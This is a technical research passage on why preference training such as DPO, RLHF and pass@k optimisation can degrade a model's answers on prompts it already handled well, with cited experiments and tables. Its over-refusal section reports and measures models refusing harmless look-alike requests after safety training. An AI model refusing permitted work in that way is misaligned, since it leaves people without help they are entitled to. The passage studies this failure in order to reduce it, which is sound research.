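Researchers would first sort the training prompts and some held-out prompts into good and bad, using several responses to each from the reference policy. Low reward is a weak criterion for "bad", so they could also check whether a stronger model or a human expert gives a clearly better answer. They would then draw fresh responses from the reference policy as the baseline. Any luck in the sorting would affect the baseline and the trained models' scores equally, which removes the regression to the mean described above. A different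 judge from the one used for sorting should score the final answers, because a judge that overrates certain answers would do so again on the fresh responses.

The experiment needs three training runs from the same reference policy: one on the good prompts alone, one that adds the bad prompts, and one that instead adds the same number of new good prompts. The third run shows the effect of extra training on its own. Drift caused by the loss doesn't depend on the bad prompts, so it should appear even without them. The effect of adding the bad prompts would then show up in performance on the held-out prompts.

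| Effect of adding bad prompts on held-out bad prompts | Effect on held-out good prompts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | Interference, with a real trade-off |
| Worse | Worse | Poor pairs or wrong labels |
| Better | No change | Little harmful interference |

Researchers could distinguish the effect of poor pairs from interference more clearly by repeating the run with bad prompts whose preferred answers experts have checked. If performance on the good prompts still fell, poor preferred answers could not be the reason.

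The test would have to be fairly large. It would need roughly 4,900 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change from a 50% win rate. A quarter of AlpacaEval's questions is only about 200 prompts, and with one comparison per prompt the standard error would be 3.5 points. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times. In the study of hard prompts, Tulu's corrected win rate varied from 28.2% to 30.8% across three samples of easier prompts, a wider spread than the two-point effect.

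## Does training on harmful prompts make models refuse harmless ones?

A model is over-refusing when it declines to explain how to kill a Python process because the question resembles one about killing a person. Over-refusal is the most familiar practical case of a model getting worse on prompts it used to answer well. Here, the bad prompts are harmful requests that the model answers when people would prefer a refusal, and the good prompts are similar-looking but harmless requests that it already answers properly. Safety training tries to make the model refuse the bad prompts, but may also make it refuse the good ones.

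If the labels are correct, the drift caused by the DPO loss would make refusals of harmless look-alikes rarer, if it had any effect. A rise in these refusals therefore points to the shared parameters as the cause.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition of over-refusal, in which a model withholds a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

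The two best-known tests of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023) and OR-Bench, differ in how researchers made the prompts. *XSTest* has 250 safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. The hard subset of OR-Bench has 1,319 harmless prompts, which a language model generated from toxic seed words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends *XSTest* to 580 prompts of 12 types and counts partial refusals separately from full ones.

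Scoring methods vary too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a filter for typical refusal phrases, while *CompassDPO* (2026) has GPT-4.1 mini judge each response with OR-Bench's official instructions. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) checked an automatic judge against human labels on 300 responses and found it was right 88.7% of the time. If a judge wrongly flagged 11% of proper answers as refusals, a model that never refused a harmless request would still appear to refuse 11% of them. Comparing refusal rates before and after training with the same judge is therefore safer than relying on the absolute rates.

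The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge three chat models. Gemma-7B-it complied with 70% of the XSTest prompts, fewer than Llama-2-7B-Chat (80%) or Llama-2-13B-Chat (75%). On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Gemma complied most often, with 62% compared with 26% and 20% for the two Llama models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

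### Why refusals spread to similar requests

By the first-order rule, a training step that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse another if the relevant gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and a harmless look-alike 2% of the time. Training adds 5 to the log-odds of refusing the harmful request, raising the refusal rate for that request to 94%. If 60% of that shift carries over to the look-alike, its refusal rate rises from 2% to 29%. For an unrelated request that also starts at 2% but receives 20% of the shift, the rate rises to only 5%.

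*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the coupling between prompts, or how strongly training on one can affect the other, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It used 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The coupling between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout training. But the measure is the size of a matrix, which has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

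Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring the direction of the effect. For each look-alike, they computed one gradient for answering it and another for refusing it, and compared both with the gradients for refusing harmful prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful-prompt gradients were more similar to the gradient for refusing the look-alike than to the one for answering it, so a small training step on the harmful prompts makes refusing the look-alike more likely relative to answering it helpfully. The gradients for different harmful prompts also resembled each other closely, so their side effects on a look-alike tend to have the same sign and add up.

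Part of this similarity may come from the responses. Refusals repeat the same few phrases, so two refusals can have similar gradients even if the requests are unrelated. Comparing the harmful-prompt gradients with the gradient for refusing an ordinary request, such as a question about hurricanes, would help test this. If that gradient were just as similar to them, the resemblance between the prompts would matter less than this explanation implies.

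*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also provides evidence that the form of the response matters. It compares training on refusal statements with training on rationales alone. The rationale-only models had fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that, in three models, over-refused prompts have representations more similar to those of malicious prompts than normal prompts do. That fits the gradient account, but over-refusal could also cause the similarity, if the representations partly encode that the model is going to refuse.

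Better evidence comes from changing the coupling and measuring refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added a stage before safety training that pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes apart. After the same safety training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 71% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% without the extra stage, and its safety score barely changed (94% and 95%). Adding look-alikes to the fine-tuning data instead raised compliance only to 53%, so exposure to such prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

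### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

Most of the clearest experiments use SFT, so they show that refusals can spread but not how much they spread under preference training.

The most extreme version is to train on refusals alone. Zbib and colleagues did this with five models that can respond in Arabic, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. Three of the models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

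Mixing in helpful examples prevents this collapse. When 30% of the training examples were refusals, a model called ALLaM refused 28.1% of harmless prompts and 94.7% of harmful ones. With 5% refusals, it refused 17.7% and 92.4%. Zbib and colleagues warn against concluding that the share of refusals caused these differences, because they didn't fully equalise the amount of training across mixtures.

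Some of the unnecessary refusals also disappeared with further training. When trained on the mixture with 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 but 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed above 92%. The gradient account predicts this improvement when the data include harmless prompts that can counteract the tendency to refuse.

Helpful examples that resemble the harmful prompts seem to work best at keeping models from refusing harmless look-alikes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares about 22,000 ordinary instructions with only 248 harmless requests built around wording from the harmful training prompts. The ordinary instructions led to strong over-refusal, while the much smaller matched set gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. This suggests that the ratio of refusals to answers isn't all that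 matters, since the larger set should have done better if it were.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models on their own checked responses and adds harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording. This reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers compared with training on refusals alone. Reducing over-refusal therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, at least when its original training set contains only refusals.

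Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data doesn't always work so well. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, adding XSTest prompts left OR-Bench compliance at 59% in Llama 3 8B and lowered it slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 72% to 69%. Qwen2.5-7B still refused about a quarter of the XSTest prompts, even though it was trained on prompts from that test. Either training stopped before the added prompts had their full effect, or the 1,000 refusals outweighed them.

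### Preference training on safety data

The gradients above come from SFT. DPO may spread refusals to harmless prompts less, since Sasaki and Sato found less interference under DPO than under SFT in GPT-2 models. But that advantage probably depends on the two responses in a pair sharing wording, and preference training on safety data usually pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request. Those two responses share few words, so the advantage may be smaller here.

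In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report an example of this trade-off. They fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models to reason about safety policies before answering, then applied DPO to pairs of better and worse reasoning. On 200 risky prompts from real conversations, DPO raised the share of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 8.2% to 19.3%. With that many prompts, the increase is too large to be sampling noise alone, though another training run might give a different figure.

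Zbib and colleagues tested DPO more broadly, after the SFT stage described above. They used 10,000 harmful prompts, for which the preferred response was a refusal, and 10,000 harmless prompts. In the version shown here, the preferred response to each harmless prompt was a helpful answer, and the rejected response was a refusal. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

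| Model | Before safety training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |

DPO never improved both refusal rates. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both fell in the first three models, though ALLaM's refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed, and both rose in Llama. The data trained the models to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, but DPO seems mostly to have raised or lowered each model's general tendency to refuse. We would expect this if the models use many of the same mechanisms to refuse both kinds of prompt.

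The Llama result deserves less weight than the others. With a different set of harmless pairs, two Llama runs that differed in the labelled order of the data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues didn't control the order in which the optimiser actually saw the examples, so they treat this as a sign of fragility. A nine-point rise in a single run could easily come from the same instability. The study also lacks the DPO run without harmful pairs needed to attribute the change to them.

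Refusals of harmful prompts can also fall by more than harmful answers rise. In the human audit, only 25 of the 44 responses that failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused replies.

In Hausa, DPO reduced false refusals, the opposite of what Kumarage and colleagues found. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned only on the best Hausa data refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The paper attributes the drop to DPO's comparison of a preferred refusal with a rejected harmful answer. But on its own, that comparison pushes the model towards refusal, so it can't explain the drop.

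This result fits the definition of good and bad prompts, although it looks like a counterexample. DPO's reference policy was the model after SFT, which already refused many harmless requests. Those harmless requests were therefore bad prompts for the DPO stage, and training improved the answers to them. Whether DPO causes over-refusal depends partly on how much over-refusal the previous stage has already caused.

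Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the broader conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Equilibrate RLHF*. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 260,000 general examples mixed with varying amounts of safety data. As the safety data increased, the average score on 11 general benchmarks tended to fall. They also report that a model trained with DPO on safety data alone struggled with harmless requests, such as explaining the greenhouse effect, while one trained on helpfulness data alone gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Combining the two datasets still left weaknesses in both helpfulness and safety.

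These results show that the two aims conflict, but not necessarily that the model over-refuses. A general benchmark score can fall because the model refuses or because it answers less well, and the average doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### When preferences conflict with a separate score

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, give a theorem about another way DPO can improve one thing and worsen another. They assume each response has a preference label and a separate cost, such as its length, whether it is wrong, or how unsafe it is. In a *conflict pair*, the preferred response has the higher cost. All other pairs are *matching pairs*. They call a rise in the model's expected cost *constraint drift*.

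A DPO step on a conflict pair tends to raise the expected cost, and a step on a matching pair tends to lower it. In the theorem, each pair's contribution is the product of its current weight in the DPO loss, the difference in cost between its two responses, and a factor for how strongly learning the pair changes the expected cost. If the total contribution from conflict pairs exceeds the total from matching pairs, a sufficiently small step raises the expected cost. The theorem assumes that the last factor is positive, so that learning to prefer a costlier response raises the expected cost.

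At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight. If the last factor is also about equal for the two kinds of pair, developers can estimate the balance before training:

repair ÷ pressure ≈ (sum of cost differences over matching pairs) / (sum of cost differences over conflict pairs).

A ratio below 1 predicts drift, and a ratio of 1 or more predicts that the data will correct themselves. Liu and Yan tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets, varying the weight of the conflict pairs. The table shows the change in expected cost at the two extremes.

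| Dataset and cost | Conflict pairs | Change without conflict pairs | Change with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, length in characters | 57% | −46 | +20 |
| TL;DR, summary length | 58% | −5.1 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K, chance of a wrong answer | 71% | −13.8 points | +5.9 points |
| ARC, chance of a wrong answer | 58% | −11.6 points | +1.9 points |
| Math-Calc, chance of a wrong answer | 56% | −13.6 points | +2.6 points |
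| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety cost | 2.5% | −0.004 | −0.003 |

In the first five datasets, the drop in performance grew steadily as the conflict pairs gained weight, and the ratio correctly predicted the direction of the change under ordinary DPO. The size of the change is less certain, because another comparison in the same paper gives a rise of 59 characters on HelpSteer2 instead of 20. The researchers also calculated these figures from the model's relative preference for the two recorded responses in each pair, so they don't show how long or how accurate the model's new answers would be.

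No harmful drift appeared on the only safety dataset. Its labels favour helpful responses, and these were less safe than the rejected ones in only 2.5% of pairs. Even if the preferred responses were less safe more often, the dataset would test whether training for helpfulness makes a model less safe, which is the opposite problem to refusing harmless prompts.

To apply the theorem to over-refusal, we can set the cost to 1 for refusing a harmless request and 0 for everything else. Both responses to a harmful prompt then have the same cost, so the pair contributes nothing to the balance, even if training on it makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the interference at issue here. It does cover pairs on harmless requests in which a refusal is labeled as the better response. By the estimate above, over-refusal should grow if these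 pairs outnumber those in which an answer is labeled as better than a refusal.

### Other causes of over-refusal

Labels that reward caution would cause over-refusal even without interference. Annotators may prefer a refusal whenever a request looks risky, or a rule may mark every safe response as preferred, even if it is unhelpful. Tan and colleagues criticise labelling all safe responses "chosen" and all unsafe ones "rejected" because this ignores finer differences between responses.

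Models can probably learn to over-refuse without cautious labels, though. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and the models still refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Some of the 1,000 prompts may have been harmless, which would weaken this evidence. Researchers could check by having people relabel the prompts, removing every mistaken refusal, and training again. If over-refusal stayed the same, the labels would not be the cause.

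In RLHF, the fault may lie in the reward model. If it can't distinguish a harmless look-alike from a harmful request, it rewards refusing both, and the policy learns to refuse both. This is easy to test before training the policy, by having the reward model score a good answer and a refusal for each look-alike. If the refusals score higher, the policy should over-refuse even when trained only on harmless prompts. Interference could still be the original cause, because the reward model also shares its parameters across prompts and may have learned from harmful requests to reward refusals too widely.

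Developers may also choose to accept some over-refusal. Among Zbib and colleagues' models that could reach both targets, raising the minimum refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points. That might be acceptable for a moderation service but not for a general assistant. However, the developer's choice doesn't explain why the model can't refuse the additional harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones.

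A developer's policy also determines what counts as a good response to a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 with refusal training and GPT-5 Thinking with "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers also trained two smaller models, one with each method, using the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. A difference in over-refusal between these two models would therefore come from the method.

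Over-refusal can appear even without further training. *XSTest* reports that adding a safety instruction to the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, reduced unsafe responses but also caused refusals of safe requests. Tests of interference therefore have to use the same system prompt before and after training.

To separate interference from these other causes, researchers could keep the look-alike pairs, their labels, the reward model and the system prompt fixed, and change only the harmful prompts. One run would use harmful prompts that resemble the look-alikes, another would use the same number that don't, and a third would replace them with ordinary harmless prompts. If refusals of look-alikes rose most in the first run, the resemblance would be the likely cause. If they rose equally in the first two but less in the third, the model would more likely have learned a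 general habit of refusing, which is still interference but doesn't depend on similar wording. If they rose equally in all three, the harmful prompts would not be the cause.

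## Do online methods show the same effect?

Online training can lower performance on good prompts for the same two reasons as DPO. If it maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, it has the same optimum as DPO and drifts just as far on a good prompt. Prompts also share parameters, so training on one can interfere with another. But online training takes a different route to the optimum and catches some errors that offline training misses, so it may do less damage in practice.

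### The same optimum, reached at different speeds

DPO comes from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, and that solution doesn't depend on where the training responses come from. In the earlier example with two responses, where 80% of people prefer *a* and λ = 1, RLHF with the true reward moves the good prompt from 80% to 94% and the bad prompt from 50% to 80%, as DPO does.

The speeds differ, though. Under DPO, the margins on the two prompts grow at the same rate. Online training learns from the responses the model currently gives, so it learns little about a choice the model almost always makes the same way. Suppose the model gives *a* with probability q, and a share p of people prefer *a*. A basic policy-gradient step, which follows the gradient of the RLHF objective itself, changes the log-odds of *a* in proportion to

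q(1 − q) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − λ · margin].

The factor q(1 − q) starts at 0.16 on the good prompt and 0.25 on the bad one, so the bad prompt moves faster. If training stops when the bad prompt reaches 67%, the good prompt has risen to about 86%, compared with 89% under DPO. Where the model already gives *a* 99% of the time, the pull is 4% as strong as it is at 50%, so online training changes such prompts very little.

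The same factor slows learning on very bad prompts. If the model gives the better response only 1% of the time, the update towards it is just as small. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its pairs can contain a good response that the model rarely gives. These speeds apply only to the basic method, since many online algorithms rescale the rewards within each prompt, which changes how fast the model learns on each one.

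Online training also covers responses that nobody compared in advance. Offline DPO can move most of the probability on a good prompt to such a response without increasing the loss. In online training, a response that becomes common soon appears in the samples and the reward model scores it, which helps only if the score is right.

Having only one label per prompt is also a problem for online methods. DPO pushes the policy towards whichever response the annotator chose. A reward model with a separate score for every response would do the same, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. But a real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so it can learn from the labels on other prompts that people often disagree.

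In online DPO, the result depends on how the new pairs are labelled. If a different person judges each pair, the labels will come to reflect the 80–20 split. If a reward model always marks its higher-scoring response as preferred, every label will favour *a*, and training will push the policy towards always giving *a*.

### What if each round replaces the reference policy?

Online DPO often runs in rounds, in which developers sample responses from the current model, label them and train on the new pairs. If the reference policy remains the original model, extra rounds don't move the optimum, because new samples change how often each pair appears but not the margin that minimises the loss on that pair.

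Some methods update the reference policy as well. Hu and colleagues mention a variant of DPO that does this during training. If each round starts from the latest model and uses it as the new reference, the drift compounds, because every round multiplies the odds by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/λ) again. On a good prompt, the odds after n rounds are

[p/(1 − p)]^(1 + n/λ).

| Completed rounds (λ = 1) | Good prompt (ideal 80%) | Bad prompt (ideal 80%) |
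|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 94% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 98.5% |

After the first round, the bad prompt matches people's preferences exactly, so it is a good prompt for the second round and drifts like any other good prompt.

Running n full rounds with penalty strength λ has the same effect as running one round with λ/n. For example, ten rounds at λ = 1 produce the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1, even though each round seems to make only a small change. This calculation assumes every round reaches its optimum. Shorter rounds move the policy less, but the penalty still doesn't keep it close to the original model.

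### When the model can't reach the optimum

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the policy can reach it. Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods can produce different policies when the model is under constraints such as limited capacity, weight decay or early stopping.

This is because RLHF and DPO measure error differently. At each prompt, the RLHF objective is a constant minus λ · KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r is the ideal solution. So if the policy can't equal π_r, RLHF minimizes this divergence on average across prompts. DPO instead fits the policy's implied preferences as closely as possible to the recorded comparisons.

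Hu and colleagues liken this to the difference between KL(π ‖ π_r) and KL(π_r ‖ π). The first heavily penalises a policy for giving responses that π_r almost never gives, and the second for rarely giving responses that π_r gives often.

Their test with a penalty on the size of the probabilities, a form of weight decay, measured how far apart the two policies moved, not which was better. The two-response example can show what happens to good and bad prompts. The first limit in the table below adds to both methods a penalty equal to the sum of the squared probabilities. The second uses the model from the Berlin Wall example, in which a single adjustable number controls both prompts.

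| Limit on the model (λ = 1) | Method | Bad prompt (starts at 50%, ideal 80%) | Good prompt (starts at 80%, ideal 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 80% | 94% |
| Penalty on the probabilities | RLHF | 67% | 82% |
| Penalty on the probabilities | DPO | 66% | 88% |
| One adjustable number | RLHF | 63% | 74% |
| One adjustable number | DPO | 59% | 76% |

Which method better preserves performance on good prompts depends on what limits the model. When the limit is the penalty, RLHF preserves performance on the good prompt better and improves it on the bad prompt by about as much. When the limit is having only one adjustable number, RLHF improves performance on the bad prompt more but also lowers it more on the good prompt.

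Large models have several such limits at once, so the shared optimum is a poor predictor of how the two methods will differ in practice. Hu and colleagues cite *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu, He and Wipf, 2025) for a fuller analysis of early stopping and weight decay.

### Interference when a program checks the answers

The most direct evidence of interference in online training comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) study models trained to succeed within several attempts.

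If p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to problem x is correct, then *pass@1* is the average of p(x) over all problems. *Pass@k* is the average chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k for each problem. Some developers train directly for pass@k, because a system that can check its own answers can try more than once. But many systems get only one attempt, so a fall in pass@1 matters.

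For each problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p(x) multiplied by the weight

w(x) = k(1 − p(x))^(k−1).

This weight strongly favours hard problems, as the values for k = 8 show.

| Chance of a correct answer | Weight in pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 |

The weight is never negative, so pass@1 and pass@k never conflict on a single problem. If every problem had its own parameters, a small training step for pass@k could not lower pass@1. But Barakat and colleagues cite earlier work on code generation in which pass@k rose while pass@1 fell.

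Their explanation uses an *agreement score*, a(x), which is the inner product of the gradient of p(x) with the gradient of pass@1. If the score is negative, a small step that improves problem x lowers the average over all problems. The inner product of the two overall gradients is then

⟨∇pass@k, ∇pass@1⟩ = average of w(x) · a(x).

The average agreement score can be negative with the pass@k weights, but not with equal weights, because then it is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. Suppose two easy problems each have a success rate of 90% and an agreement score of +2, and one hard problem has a success rate of 10% and a score of −1. The plain average is +1. In pass@8, the easy problems have almost no weight and the hard one has a weight of 3.8, so the weighted average is about −1.3, and a small step that raises pass@8 would lower pass@1.

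A larger k makes this more likely if the problems with negative scores are also the hardest. Barakat and colleagues prove that the gradients must conflict once k passes a threshold. Suppose a tenth of the problems have clearly negative scores and success rates of at most 10%, and all the others have success rates of at least 50%. If no positive score is more than ten times as large as the smallest negative score in magnitude, k = 9 is enough. The threshold rises slowly with that ratio, reaching 17 at a ratio of 1,000.

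A small worked case uses one easy and one hard problem with nearly identical inputs but opposite correct answers. The model solves the easy problem 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. A single large step to improve pass@10 raises it from 83% to 95% but lowers pass@1 from 48% to 46%. Working through the step with the same settings shows that success on the hard problem rises to about 21%, while success on the easy one falls to about 72%. A small step to improve pass@1 would slightly raise success on the easy problem and lower it on the hard one. The interference is the same in both cases, and the weights on the problems determine which one gets worse.

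### Do real models have these conflicts?

Barakat and colleagues measured agreement scores in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They sampled 2,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, drew 32 answers to each and kept only the very easy and very hard problems. They took the gradients in each model's final hidden layer, not over all its weights.

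| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems kept | 86 (success below 10%) | 29 (success below 5%) |
| Easy problems kept (success above 85%) | 464 | 627 |
| Average agreement score, equal weights | +0.0028 | +0.030 |
| Average agreement score, pass@k weights | −0.0011 | −0.274 |

In both models, hard problems tended to have negative scores and easy problems positive ones, so the pass@k weights made the average negative. The result for Llama held for every combination of thresholds tested.

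The choice of problems may exaggerate the conflict. The test leaves out problems of medium difficulty, where the success rate is often easiest to change. For example, in a model with two possible answers, the gradient of p(x) is proportional to p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is largest when p(x) is 50%. The missing problems could therefore make up much of the pass@1 gradient, and including them could change the hard problems' agreement scores.

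The scores of the hard problems are also noisy, because the formula estimates each gradient from correct answers alone. The weights reported for Llama match hard problems with only one to three correct answers out of 32 (k = 32), so a few answers determine the sign of the weighted average.

A similar test on programming problems gives less clear results. In Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 5.6% of pairs among 164 problems had negative inner products. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a different set of 60 problems, 23.3% did. But the strongest conflicts were mostly between two easy problems. Only one of the ten pairs listed, five for each model, combines an easy problem with a hard one.

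Some of these conflicts may not be real. In two of the ten pairs, the model solved both problems every time. A 100% success rate can't rise, so the true gradient there is zero, or nearly zero if the real rate is slightly lower. The large inner products in those pairs therefore probably come from sampling noise.

### Which problems got worse in training?

The training experiment is stronger evidence, because it measures what the model does after many training steps. Barakat and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8. They ran the experiment five times, each with 2,000 randomly chosen problems, and tested the model on 500 held-out problems, sampling 32 answers to each.

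| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Over the whole run, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. The gradients here cover all the adapter weights, and the problems include every level of difficulty. The cosine was slightly positive at the start and became negative only during training, so a gradient check before training would not have predicted the decline in pass@1. The positive starting value also suggests that the strong conflict in the earlier test may be partly due to the problems selected for it.

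Barakat and colleagues don't report which of the 500 problems got worse, but the two averages give some indication. Average pass@8 rose, so success rates must have risen on some problems, and average pass@1 fell, so they must have fallen on others. For both to happen, the gains must have come mainly on problems with low success rates and the losses mainly on problems with higher ones. A rise from 2% to 5% on a hard problem raises its pass@8 from 15% to 34%, while a fall from 95% to 90% on an easy problem hardly changes its pass@8.

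This is close to the pattern in question, in which a model improves on prompts it handled badly and gets worse on prompts it handled well. The training objective can't explain it without shared parameters, because pass@8 never rewards a lower chance of success on any problem. Also, none of the 500 test problems was in the training data, so every change in performance on them came through shared parameters.

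The shared change may be a general increase in the model's randomness rather than a clash between particular problems. More varied answers help when the model's usual answer is wrong but hurt when it is right. This would still be interference, but it would affect almost every easy problem a little instead of a few a lot.

The experiment also lacks a matching run that trains for pass@1. If pass@1 had fallen in that run too, the weights on hard problems would not be the main cause of the drop. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from training covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

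It is also unclear how far the result applies to preference training. The training signal was a program's check rather than a human preference, and ordinary RLHF doesn't give hard prompts the extra weight that pass@k does. But developers can create similar weights in other ways, such as including hard prompts more often. A hard prompt included ten times as often as an easy one has ten times the influence on each update, whatever the objective.

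### Can whole-model gradients hide a conflict?

Training on one set of examples can seriously harm a model's performance on another even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on four subjects in turn with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. Each row of the table shows one subject's score after each stage.

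| Test subject | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

The mathematics score rose almost 7 points in the mathematics stage and fell nearly 9 over the next two. The code score fell about 2 points in the mathematics stage and then changed little, and the question-answering score did not fall during the creative writing stage. The stages after mathematics contained no mathematics problems, so nothing in the data corrected the decline. Missing data explains only part of it, because training on all four subjects together also left the mathematics score below that of a model trained on mathematics alone.

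During this joint training, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero for the whole model. When Ding and colleagues computed it separately for each module, the gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and feed-forward modules and consistently agreed in others. The whole model's inner product is the sum of its modules' inner products, so positive and negative values can cancel.

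This cancellation doesn't explain the damage by itself. By the first-order rule, only the total matters, so a very small step with a total of zero would leave mathematics unchanged. Ding and colleagues therefore add a second term. If later training moves the weights by δ, the loss on mathematics changes by

(gradient · δ) + ½ · (average curvature along δ) · ‖δ‖².

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. At the end of the mathematics stage, the gradient for mathematics should be small, because training has brought the model close to a minimum of the loss. A large enough move away from that minimum raises the loss, and raises it more in directions with higher curvature. If the weights move by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05 in a direction where the curvature is 10 and by 0.3 where it is 60.

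The same reasoning applies to a prompt that a model already answers as well as it can. Its gradient is near zero, so the first-order rule predicts almost no harm from training on other prompts. The harm comes from the curvature term, which grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a gradient test at the start of training can easily miss it.

Ding and colleagues support this account by locating the sensitive weights. They looked for units that mathematics and question answering both use, and that training on question answering changed a lot, against the changes from mathematics training. The curvature for mathematics along the selected direction was four to seven times that along comparable random directions. Reversing the later changes on a budget of 9.8% recovered 57% of the accuracy that mathematics had lost to question answering, with little effect on question answering.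 A short return to mathematics training at the end of the sequence raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, so the later stages had not erased what the model had learned.

Training on different subjects mostly changed different neurons. Among the 10% of neurons that changed most for each subject, the overlap between any two subjects was below 0.19, where 1 would mean identical sets. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.05, so the overlap is small but not negligible. The neurons most active on mathematics and question answering overlapped much more, at 0.52. Training on one subject can therefore change neurons that are used for another, even if training on that other subject barely changed them.

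Shared use of neurons doesn't fully explain the drops in score. Creative writing had the least overlap with the other subjects, yet mathematics still lost 2 points during the creative writing stage. The scores are averages for each subject, so they don't show whether the model stopped solving the problems it had solved most reliably.

### Does online training do less collateral damage?

Online training would have an advantage over DPO if it made fewer answers worse for the same improvement. The improvement must be the same because a method can also make fewer answers worse just by changing the model less, and developers can already do that with DPO by stopping earlier or raising λ.

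The most relevant comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained models with DPO and with PPO, an online method. They counted negative flips, which are answers that got worse. On all four datasets, GPT-4 Turbo judged that fewer answers got worse under PPO than under DPO. PPO also improved more answers on Anthropic's data and the Chinese dataset.

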